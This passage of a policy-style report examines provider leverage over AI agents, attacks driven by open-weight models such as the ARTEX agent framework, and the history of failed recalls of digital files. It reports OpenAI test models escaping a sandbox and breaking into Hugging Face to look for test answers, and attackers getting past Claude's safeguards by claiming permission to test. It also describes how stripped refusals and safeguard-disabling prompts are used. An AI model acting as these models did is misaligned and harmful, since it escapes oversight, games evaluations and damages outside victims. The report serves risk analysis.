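Claude's judgements are another source of error. When Anthropic's staff checked a selection of them, Claude was nearly always right when it classified work as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer may have people review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic cannot see.

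Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved hiding code that steals API keys inside what looked like normal software features. Anthropic believed many calls like these came from security tests. Another group involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, and Anthropic had no way to know whether the trades went through.

For assessing the least cautious actor, the study's most important omission is rare activity. To protect its customers' privacy, Anthropic published only groups of activity that enough customers shared, so if three people were using Claude in an exceptionally reckless way, their activity would not appear. The study is good evidence about common practice at one company, but it provides almost no evidence about the extremes. It is also already dated, because much of its data predates OpenClaw's rise at the end of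 January.

### The subscription dispute

In 2026 Anthropic tried to change how third-party agents used its models, which offers a rough test of its leverage. Claude subscribers pay a flat fee of up to $200 a month, while API customers pay per token. Some agent frameworks let users log in with a subscription and run an agent all day at the flat rate.

Anthropic had cut off outside access to Claude before. In June 2025 it gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its access, and in August it revoked OpenAI's access to the API. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 Anthropic began blocking tools that posed as Claude Code to use subscriptions. One was OpenCode, a popular free program that labelled its requests as coming from Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's engineers said such tools caused faults they could not diagnose. The new filters also banned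 some customers by mistake, and Anthropic had to reinstate them.

On April 4 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, and said it would extend the restriction to other outside frameworks. Subscribers could still connect Claude to OpenClaw, but they had to pay by the token, either as "extra usage" on top of the subscription or through the API. Some users reported that their costs rose by a factor of 10 to 50.

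The stated reason was capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web put the API cost of running one OpenClaw agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000. Analysts had estimated that heavy users would pay more than five times as much at API prices as under a flat plan. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open source. Neither side presented the change as a safety measure.

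As a replacement, Anthropic announced on May 13 that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agent tools. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described this as bringing back support for them. The plan would also have moved some of Anthropic's own automation tools onto the credit, and programmers complained that their costs would rise sharply. DoNews' *Anthropic 搁置 Claude Agent SDK Token 计费变更* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the change in mid-June, when it was due to take effect. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), Anthropic suspended it about two hours after announcing that the credit had started, and said the credit was no longer on offer.

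Per-token billing continued after the credit ended. *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (Invidious Musings, 2026) reproduces a warning that a subscriber saw in July when logging in to Claude through Pi, another outside tool. It stated that use in third-party harnesses "is billed per token". The dispute changed what people paid for Claude, but OpenClaw 2.0, from August, can still use an existing Claude subscription.

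Anthropic could identify particular frameworks, refuse their requests and enforce new terms within days, even against the world's most popular agent project. But it did not use that leverage to change what the agents were allowed to do. A user who paid the API price on April 5 could run OpenClaw with the same permissions as on April 3. Public accounts of the dispute mention Anthropic's objections to OpenClaw's name and use of subscriptions, but no request to change OpenClaw's default settings.

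The dispute therefore doesn't show how a provider would act if it thought a framework was dangerous. It might block the framework on the paid API as well, but it would probably face the same pressure from customers and rivals. While Anthropic's customers were complaining in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent.

### What a provider can still do

A provider can limit how long agents run by charging for each token, which makes an agent that sends thousands of requests a day expensive. Even companies as large as ServiceNow and Uber had used up their AI budgets for all of 2026 by May. But a high price deters people with little money, even if they are careful, and hardly affects a reckless user who is rich or a criminal who expects to make a profit.

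*Bans* work quickly on a user or framework that the provider can recognise. They can also catch innocent customers by mistake, as happened in January. A tool can avoid recognition for a while by disguising itself, as OpenCode did. Blocking OpenClaw by name would not affect the 30 similar projects, and anyone may copy its code and rename it. A banned customer may also return under another name or buy access from a reseller, as some attackers do.

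*Monitoring* is most effective in the provider's own products. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a separate classifier checks actions before they happen. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" of a software project. Claude starts to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the classifier blocks the deletion. Anthropic cannot block individual actions this way when the agent runs in somebody else's framework.

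*Training* is the one measure that applies in every framework, since they all receive the same trained model. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure. In Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A provider can also train a model to decline certain actions whatever software it runs in. Neither behavior is fully reliable, because a framework's author can instruct the model not to ask questions, and an attacker can mislead it about what it is doing. OpenClaw's security advice is to assume that somebody can manipulate the model and to limit the damage by other means.

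A provider cannot choose the default permissions in another organisation's framework, check whether a human approved an action, or remove a malicious skill from a user's computer.

The developer also can't stop a customer from leaving. OpenClaw works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's open models, and it can also use a model on the user's own machine. Users keep their tools, memory and skills when they switch models. After the January block, OpenCode's creator announced that he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. The Deep View's *What OpenClaw tells us about the future of agents* concludes that the model is becoming interchangeable, and that the advantage will go to whoever controls the architecture, permissions and costs.

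That goes a little too far. Models differ in how well they handle long tasks, so a user who leaves the best one gives up some capability. There are no good figures on how many people switched in 2026. But the size of that loss limits the provider's leverage, because users have a reason to leave if a restriction hurts them more than moving to the next best model would. If several closed providers agreed on the same restriction, the next best model would be an open one, a few months behind, and the same OpenClaw installation could run it with no provider to set the price, close the account or watch the requests.

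## Field evidence from open-weight models that people run themselves

When people run a model on their own machines, no provider has a record of what they do with it. Researchers have to rely on other evidence, such as computers that owners have left open to the internet, altered models that people share publicly, and files that attackers forget to hide. None of these gives a representative sample of users.

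### A scan of exposed machines

Ollama, a free program for running open models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. In *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS reports that it and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

Most of these machines appeared only intermittently. The scan detected 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 persistent machines accounted for roughly three quarters of all detections. The total may count some computers more than once, because home internet addresses change.

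Just over 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, which means only that a model on the machine can output a tool call. The scan could not detect whether any software would carry out the call, so a company whose agent manages its servers would look the same as a student who downloaded Qwen out of curiosity. SentinelLABS therefore overstated the evidence when it described the persistent core as "configured for action".

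Clearer evidence of intent came from 201 machines, about one in 870, that ran standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is higher because the scan detected only instructions that machines exposed. Telling a model not to refuse is a much smaller step than giving it full autonomy, and somebody might do it just to write violent fiction, so this share does not confirm the one-in-a-thousand chance used earlier to illustrate the least-cautious-actor formula, although the two figures are close.

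Most of the machines probably couldn't run a leading open model. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2.

The scan missed every machine behind a firewall and every model that people run with other software. It mostly found people who were careless about network settings or didn't mind strangers using their computers. Careful companies and competent criminals would not appear in it. The scan therefore gives a minimum for how many people run open models themselves, but it is weak evidence of how cautious they are.

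The field evidence does weaken one objection to the least-cautious-actor argument, which is that reckless people lack computing power. Anyone who finds an exposed machine that has no password can use its model while the owner pays for the electricity. About 5,000 of the machines were both capable and reliably available, with an average uptime of 87%. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, so it can be hard to find anyone to warn.

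### Models that people have altered and shared

The experiments on released weights showed that removing a model's refusals is cheap. People also do this in practice and publish the modified models. In late 2025, Casper counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that users had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

The figure of 7,000 counts uploads, not users. Many may be different sizes or compressed versions of the same few models, and one popular upload could have more users than a thousand obscure ones. Casper also showed data in which the use of open models on Hugging Face grew exponentially, but those figures include ordinary models. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file every day and one person can share a copy with many others without further downloads.

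The worst established use of open models is generating child sexual abuse images. Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against such material, which found that offenders prefer open models for this purpose. The models work offline, and nobody moderates what they produce. These image generators need no tools, passwords or unattended running time, so limiting a model's affordances would not prevent this use. Their use does confirm that people who want something every provider forbids will choose a model outside providers' control.

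### Attacks that open models drove

In the summer of 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free framework of AI agents for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator connects one, describes a goal in words, and leaves a group of agents to work out the steps. Criminals and government hackers were using it within weeks.

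Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in a post of November 24, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers now had hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A developer can find and close a reseller's account, but it has no similar control over an attacker who runs the weights.

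The NCSC reported that none of the attacks exploited a new kind of weakness, and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents made so many attempts that defenders could easily detect them, though later frameworks might be harder to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than before, so a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years could be found in minutes.

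The FBI had issued its own alert on November 13. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI explained that these models were cheap, were capable enough, and showed no visible guardrails when the operator described the work as penetration testing. CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2.

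JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the alert, in which the FBI said ARTEX users had stolen personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another group broke into a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers. According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

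The most detailed account concerns a more skilled group, which used ARTEX and DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations in 11 days from October 17. The targets were in at least 14 countries and included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. The security company CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) cites CrowdStrike as saying that a human attacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while the figure with ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

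How many of these attacks succeeded depends on the definition of success. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed victims or, with moderate confidence, probable ones. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a stricter count of nine organisations, under 5% of the targets, where CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had acted after getting in. Even the lower number is serious, because Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

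### Whether the attackers ran the weights themselves

*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) argues that these campaigns show how open weights deprive defenders of a provider's power to close a malicious user's account. Vehent, a security engineer, writes that this control exists only "while the attacker chooses to be a customer". Nearly every earlier success against malicious users of AI depended on it. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, and Anthropic had shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

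That is true of weights on an attacker's own server, but the ARTEX campaigns may not be examples of this. DeepSeek also sells cheap access to models on its own computers. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which may mean that the attackers paid for a hosted service. If so, the company running that service received their requests and could have cut them off. The attackers could then have moved the same DeepSeek model to their own server, which they could not have done with a closed model.

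Moving would have required proper hardware. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone in a single intrusion. Even spread over the full 11 days, that would average nearly 1,500 tokens a second. A good server could manage that rate, but a home computer running a large model could not.

Attackers can also run open models on hijacked hardware. Vehent cites a report from Google's threat researchers about a China-linked group that installed open models inside cloud accounts it had broken into. The models' developers had no account to close, though the cloud company or the victim could still shut the machines down. Greig describes a variation that Amazon found, in which attackers stole keys to hosted AI models and used those models to search for more keys. This is an example of what Sharkey and colleagues called a reachable capability,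 since the attackers used the access they had to get more.

Attackers have also used closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises an investigation of attacks between May and August. The four groups mostly used versions of Claude, with some DeepSeek, and all of them got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that they had permission to test the target. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care. Two groups broke into several targets despite showing little technical skill. Not having Claude's weights did not stop the attackers, although Anthropic could at least have closed their accounts once it knew about the attacks.

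### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

An open model also helped Hugging Face when it was attacked by OpenAI's models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal model, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

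Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and tried to investigate it with commercial models. 杨 (2026), in *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场*, explains that the logs contained real attack commands, which set off the models' safety filters. Hugging Face then installed GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the logs to another company.

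Hugging Face used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 in its forensic review of an intrusion that its security team had already contained, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) also mentions the model as part of the investigation, although the title of SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) suggests that the model fought off the attacker. A quick investigation still matters after containment, because a company doesn't know which passwords to replace until it knows which ones the attacker took.

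This is good evidence for Howard's view that wide access helps defenders. The filters could not distinguish a victim reading an attacker's commands from an attacker writing them. A provider could lift its filters for vetted defenders, but a company that discovers a break-in on a weekend may not have time to apply. The company can use a model already on its own servers without anyone's approval.

People disagree about how far the lesson extends. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told reporters that systems that stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, replied that this was overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the stronger argument for now, because Hugging Face has many people who know how to install a large model in an emergency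 and most hospitals don't.

The NCSC shares some of that pessimism. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, it wrote that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, though they can do much with it. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, has said that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

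### Unattended autonomy and the limits of the harm so far

ARTEX's users gave open models wide powers to act against other people's systems, with few checks on individual actions, but they did not leave the models entirely alone. The FBI found in a broader notice on December 5 that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). Trent makes the same point about Vapor Panda, whose operator directed a hierarchy of agents. None of these incidents involved an open model that somebody had given a destructive goal and then left alone, as ChaosGPT's developer tried to do with GPT-4. The clearest case of agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack is the Hugging Face breach, which involved closed models in their own developer's laboratory.

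The harm so far consists mainly of espionage, stolen data and the cost of cleaning up. It is worse than the harm recorded from OpenClaw, because the victims were outsiders who had not chosen to run an agent. But no public evidence links an open model to a mass-casualty attack or lasting damage to a country's infrastructure.

A shortage of attempts is now a poor explanation for this, though it might have been a good one in the spring of 2026. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that were visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after October 8, when ARTEX's developer took down the original code. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and both counts also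 rise when people look harder. Even so, the counts leave little doubt that many people are trying.

The models' limited abilities explain more. Lawfare judged open models extremely useful for organising attacks but noted that Kimi 2.5, from early 2026, was worse than the leading closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. Vehent points out that the ARTEX campaigns used mid-tier models and familiar techniques. Good security can stop an attacker who depends on old flaws. The NCSC's reassurance would be less convincing if open models could reliably find new ones, and GLM-5.3 has already built complete exploits in tests.

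Spies who want to read a ministry's email and thieves who want money gain little from destroying the network. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what someone who wanted to destroy it could do with the same tools.

Poor visibility certainly hides some attacks. CrowdStrike could study Vapor Panda and the four earlier groups in detail because they had all left their own servers open to the internet. Groups that don't make this mistake are harder to find. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic's misuse reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because they cover only Anthropic's models. Information also arrives late. On November 3, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later,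 the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks going back to September.

But poor visibility explains the lack of reported espionage better than the lack of reported catastrophes, because people would notice a city without power even if they could not tell who had caused it. People may also be too quick to blame AI. In mid-November, a Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to American flights and trouble at several large banks came within days of the FBI's alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that no evidence linked any of them to ARTEX.

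The absence of a catastrophe is therefore real evidence, but it covers a short period for the models that matter most. By December 5 the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for 99 days. If models like it caused catastrophes at random times, at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in that period would still be e^(−99/365), or about 76%.

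## Historical cases of digital releases that could not be withdrawn

If GLM-5.3 or a later open model caused a catastrophe, someone would presumably try to withdraw its weights. Governments and companies have tried to withdraw digital files since the early 1990s, sometimes within days of release and with the support of courts. In the best-known cases, they failed to remove every copy. A few campaigns still helped by making a file harder to find or less worth having.

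### PGP and the printed gun

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that encrypts email. The US government classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends, and one of them posted it to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, with the label "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalled thinking that the label controlled where the posting went, but the label was only advisory, and PGP quickly spread around the world. By September 1992 volunteers in several countries had helped him produce a better version in about ten languages.

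US Customs then began investigating him. His lawyer's letters, collected in *Dubois' correspondence*, explain that illegal export carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, but that no court had decided whether posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. In *News Release*, Dubois (1996) warned PGP's supporters that exporting such software was still illegal.

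By then the investigation had made PGP famous. Activists later found a legal way around the export rules, which did not cover books. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, they bought PGP's source code in 12 printed volumes, took the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them back into a computer. The US export restrictions collapsed in 2000.

PGP is a weak test of whether a determined developer could contain a release, because its author did not want to contain it. Zimmermann (2021) admitted in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that he had hoped PGP would spread all over the world. He could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped prosecutors prove intent.

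The US government moved much faster in May 2013, when a law student named Cody Wilson published the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic handgun. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. On May 8 the State Department ordered Wilson to take them down under its arms-export rules. TechRadar's *3D gun blueprints downloaded 100,000 times, US gov orders take down* mentions that the order also covered files for nine other gun components. Wilson obeyed, but he said that removing the files from all public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Motherboard's *After 100000 Downloads State Department Orders 3D Printed Gun Files Taken Down*.

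Copies of schematics for a 3D-printed gun were already on foreign websites, and Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order* found them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central owner. In 2018 a group of American states was still in court trying to keep the instructions offline.

### DeCSS and the AACS key

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with CSS and licensed the means of decrypting them only to approved manufacturers. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager published DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. Andrew Bunner posted it on his website that October and refused a demand to take it down. The industry group that licensed CSS then sued him in California and obtained an order against posting the program. The judge declined to stop him from linking to other sites that carried it, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and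 Society's *Free Speech Challenge to Trade Secret Injunction Rejected in California DeCSS Case* (2003).

Eight studios also sued in New York. One defendant, the publisher of a hacker magazine, took DeCSS off his site after a preliminary order in January 2000, but he linked to other sites that had it and urged more people to post it. He called this "electronic civil disobedience". Someone else announced a contest that offered DVDs to whoever distributed the most copies. The *Memorandum Order, in MPAA v. Reimerdes, Corley and Kazan* describes further prizes for the most elegant distribution method and the "lowest tech" one.

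In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York made the ban permanent in August 2000 and extended it to links. He thought the ban on links would matter mainly for foreign sites, which the studios arguably could not sue in America. The defendants argued that any order was pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but answered that a man who threatens to burn a pasture cannot excuse himself by pointing to an approaching wildfire. Every day that a popular site offered DeCSS, somebody who lacked it might get it there. That is a good reason to slow a file's spread, though Kaplan did not claim that his order would end it.

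The spread of DeCSS eventually defeated the California case, which had produced orders against a handful of people in more than four years of litigation. In February 2004 an appeal court ruled that DeCSS was too widely available to be a trade secret. The industry group had dropped its case a month earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Says Net-Spread DVD Code Isn’t Trade Secret* (2004). The state's supreme court had also decided that a Texan who posted the program could not be sued in California, as CDRinfo's *Justices decree DVD show must go on* reports.

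The studios protected the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, with a new system called AACS. In early 2007 a hacker published a 16-byte key that could unlock nearly all the discs then on sale. Lawyers for AACS sent letters to Google and other companies that hosted or linked to the key. According to a Stanford University account (2007), most websites complied at first. On May 1 the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key and closing the accounts of people who posted it. Users responded by flooding the site with the key, and Digg gave in within hours.

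The number of Google results for the key rose from 9,410 to more than 700,000 in a week, and exceeded 1.5 million by the middle of the year. Google's counts are rough, but the increase is clear. EDUCAUSE Review's *Naughty Bit* reported that the key also appeared in song lyrics and on coffee mugs. Techdirt's *AACS Discovers The Streisand Effect* (2007) used the case to illustrate the Streisand effect, a term Techdirt had coined after Barbra Streisand's attempt to remove some photographs from the web made them far more popular.

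### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Two of the cases concern model weights. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, on March 3, somebody posted a torrent of it on the anonymous forum 4chan. Torrent users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces a post from the following day by a user who reported running the smallest of LLaMA's four versions in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory.

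People also posted LLaMA on websites, including GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent them takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. One notice to GitHub is dated March 20, 17 days after the torrent appeared. Meta alleged that most copies of the project named in the notice infringed its copyright in the same way, so GitHub (2023) applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, or project folders. The notice did not affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

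Meta had approved each researcher individually, so before the LLaMA leak it had a list of everyone who was supposed to hold the weights. After the leak, Meta could no longer tell from that list who had them. LLaMA eventually lost most of its appeal, but mainly because Meta published much better models for anyone to download, such as Llama 3 405B in 2024.

Runway itself removed the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had published. Stability AI, which had funded the work, had once asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face noted in a discussion titled *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI had withdrawn the request, and the model stayed up. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training data, and outside experts confirmed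 about a third of them. The researchers also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report on child abuse images in the model's training data, wanted all such "tainted models" withdrawn from distribution. But Runway could delete only its own page. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that the model had also been on Civitai, another popular site for image generators. On Hugging Face itself, a user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others that the official version was gone and that they should use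 a different one.

The removal probably caused some inconvenience. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page would have stopped working until somebody pointed it at another copy, and newcomers would have had to work out which copy to trust. But offenders who had already saved the model could keep using it.

### Why the copies survived

Kaplan explained the difficulty by comparing two kinds of epidemic. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but finding the first patient does very little to stop a disease that people catch from one another. Piracy of printed books was like the poisoned well, because investigators could trace the copies back to a printing press. DeCSS was like the contagious disease, because everybody who received it could pass on a perfect copy. Kaplan saw that the comparison fails in one respect, because sick people go to a doctor for a cure, while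 people who have a useful program have no reason to report themselves.

A recall of digital files has to be almost perfect. If the Liberator's 100,000 downloads had each gone to a different person, and the State Department had persuaded 99.9% of those people to delete the files, 100 people would still have had them, and any one of them could have started the spread again. The government also had no list of who had downloaded the files. Cars can be recalled largely because manufacturers and licensing authorities know who owns them.

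National borders make a release harder to withdraw, since a court can usually give orders only to people within its jurisdiction. Programmers in Norway were involved in both the PGP and DeCSS cases, and American authorities could do little about them. Even within the United States, the DVD group had trouble suing a Texas resident.

Attempts at suppression also drew attention to several of these releases, but the evidence that they caused the spread is uneven. It is very strong for the AACS key, where the number of copies rose sharply in the week of Digg's ban. It is much weaker for the Liberator, which people had downloaded 100,000 times before the government acted. Runway's quiet removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 provoked no revolt comparable to Digg's. People seem to copy a file in protest when they sympathise with its users, as many did with people who wanted private email or to play their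 own discs. A model notorious for making abuse images has fewer public defenders, and one that helped terrorists would probably have fewer still.

### Recall and friction

A recall succeeds only if no usable copy remains. Adding friction is a more modest aim, because copies can still exist as long as they are harder to find, more expensive to use or out of date. Several attempts to add friction partly worked, for reasons that differ from case to case.

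MIT tried in 1994 to make an old version of PGP obsolete without having to find or delete existing copies. PGP 2.3a potentially infringed American patents, and RSA Data Security, which held rights to those patents, would not support a fully compatible replacement. MIT therefore put a timer in its new version, PGP 2.6. Abelson, Schiller and colleagues (1994) explained in *Questions and Answers about MIT's Release of PGP 2.6* that the program would start writing messages in a slightly different format on September 1. PGP 2.6 could read both formats, but PGP 2.3a could read only the old one, so anyone who kept it would gradually become unable to read email from friends who had upgraded.

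Because PGP's source code was public, other programmers could alter the timer. By the end of September a Norwegian, Ståle Schumacher, had changed a few lines of code and released an international version with the timer disabled by default. Other programmers had made their own altered versions, and Schumacher (1994) complained in *Pretty Good Privacy version 2.6.i* that there were suddenly "ten different PGP versions, not two". Nobody seems to have counted how many Americans upgraded as MIT wished. Outside America, the restriction lasted about as long as it took one person to remove it. Roughly the same thing happened to the refusals that developers trained into open-weight models.

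The designers of AACS expected leaks and planned for them. After a breach, manufacturers replaced the compromised player software, and new discs would not play on the old version. The Los Angeles Times (2007) pointed out that the published key would therefore soon be useless on new films, though it still worked on discs people already owned. The blog Freedom to Tinker added that each replacement took at least several weeks, and that attackers could extract several keys at once, publish one, and hold back the others until the studios had blocked it.

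EternalBlue shows how much a repair can achieve when nobody tries to recall a release. The US National Security Agency used this program to break into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing system. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on April 14, 2017. Early reports were alarming, but Microsoft announced that night that it had already fixed the flaws, according to an update to Roberts (2017), *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*. It had released the repair on March 14. Russo, in an analysis on an Indiana University website, inferred from the timing that the agency had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

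The patch protected every computer that received it, no matter who had a copy of EternalBlue. Many owners had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to spread around the world. CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc for years* predicted that attacks on unpatched machines would continue for years. In *EternalBlue Exploit*, the security company Panda Security still considers the program dangerous, mainly to old equipment such as medical devices that hospitals cannot easily update. Panda sells protection against such attacks, but its assessment is plausible. The exploit became obsolete only as fast as owners patched their computers.

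### The campaign against Cobalt Strike

The most successful campaign in this history targeted unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security teams use to imitate attackers. Criminals have used these "cracked" copies since the program appeared in 2012. In April 2023 the program's owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security organisation for the health sector, in legal and technical action against them (Microsoft, *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, 2023).

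Fortra and its partners targeted the servers and internet domains that criminals used with Cobalt Strike, and did not try to delete the program from the criminals' computers. An attacker using Cobalt Strike normally runs a server that sends commands to the victims' machines, and investigators can often recognise such a server from outside. Fortra and its partners automated the process of finding these servers, checking that they were unauthorised and notifying the companies that hosted them. They also seized more than 200 domains and redirected the traffic, so that infected machines could no longer reach the attackers through them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these domains were generally under American jurisdiction, because the partners worked through American courts.

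Britain's National Crime Agency led a wider operation with police in several countries. It flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them (86%), according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. In the United States, the average time from detecting a server to taking it down fell to less than a week. By March 2025, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in circulation had fallen by 80%, according to Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025).

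Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, so it has an interest in a good result. It can also count only the copies it sees, and some attackers may have hidden their servers better or switched to another tool. The files are presumably still on many private drives. Even so, 593 closures in many countries are hard to dismiss, because a criminal whose server disappears within a week has to keep paying for new ones and setting them up.

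The formula from the least-cautious-actor argument shows that friction helps most when a file has not yet spread far. Suppose that each holder of a model has a 0.001 chance of giving it full autonomy, and that friction removes 80% of the holders. With 1,000 holders initially, the chance that at least one grants full autonomy falls from 63% to 18%. With 10,000, it falls only from over 99.9% to 86%. The calculation also overestimates the benefit of friction, because it assumes that reckless holders give up as easily as everyone else. A criminal who expects to make money will put up with far more trouble than a curious student.

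A similar campaign might work against some AI agents. ARTEX kept spreading after its developer took down the original code, but researchers can see many of its control panels from the internet. Reporting each panel to its hosting company might at least make the attackers keep changing hosts. Reporting panels would not stop someone who runs a model and its scaffold on a private machine that accepts no outside connections.

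### Suppression that nobody hears about

Most of these cases are famous partly because an attempt at suppression failed. When websites comply with a company's takedown letters and the file disappears, there is no story to report. The AACS campaign began much like this, with most sites quietly complying. If Digg's users hadn't noticed the deletions, the letters might have worked fairly well, and hardly anyone would remember them.

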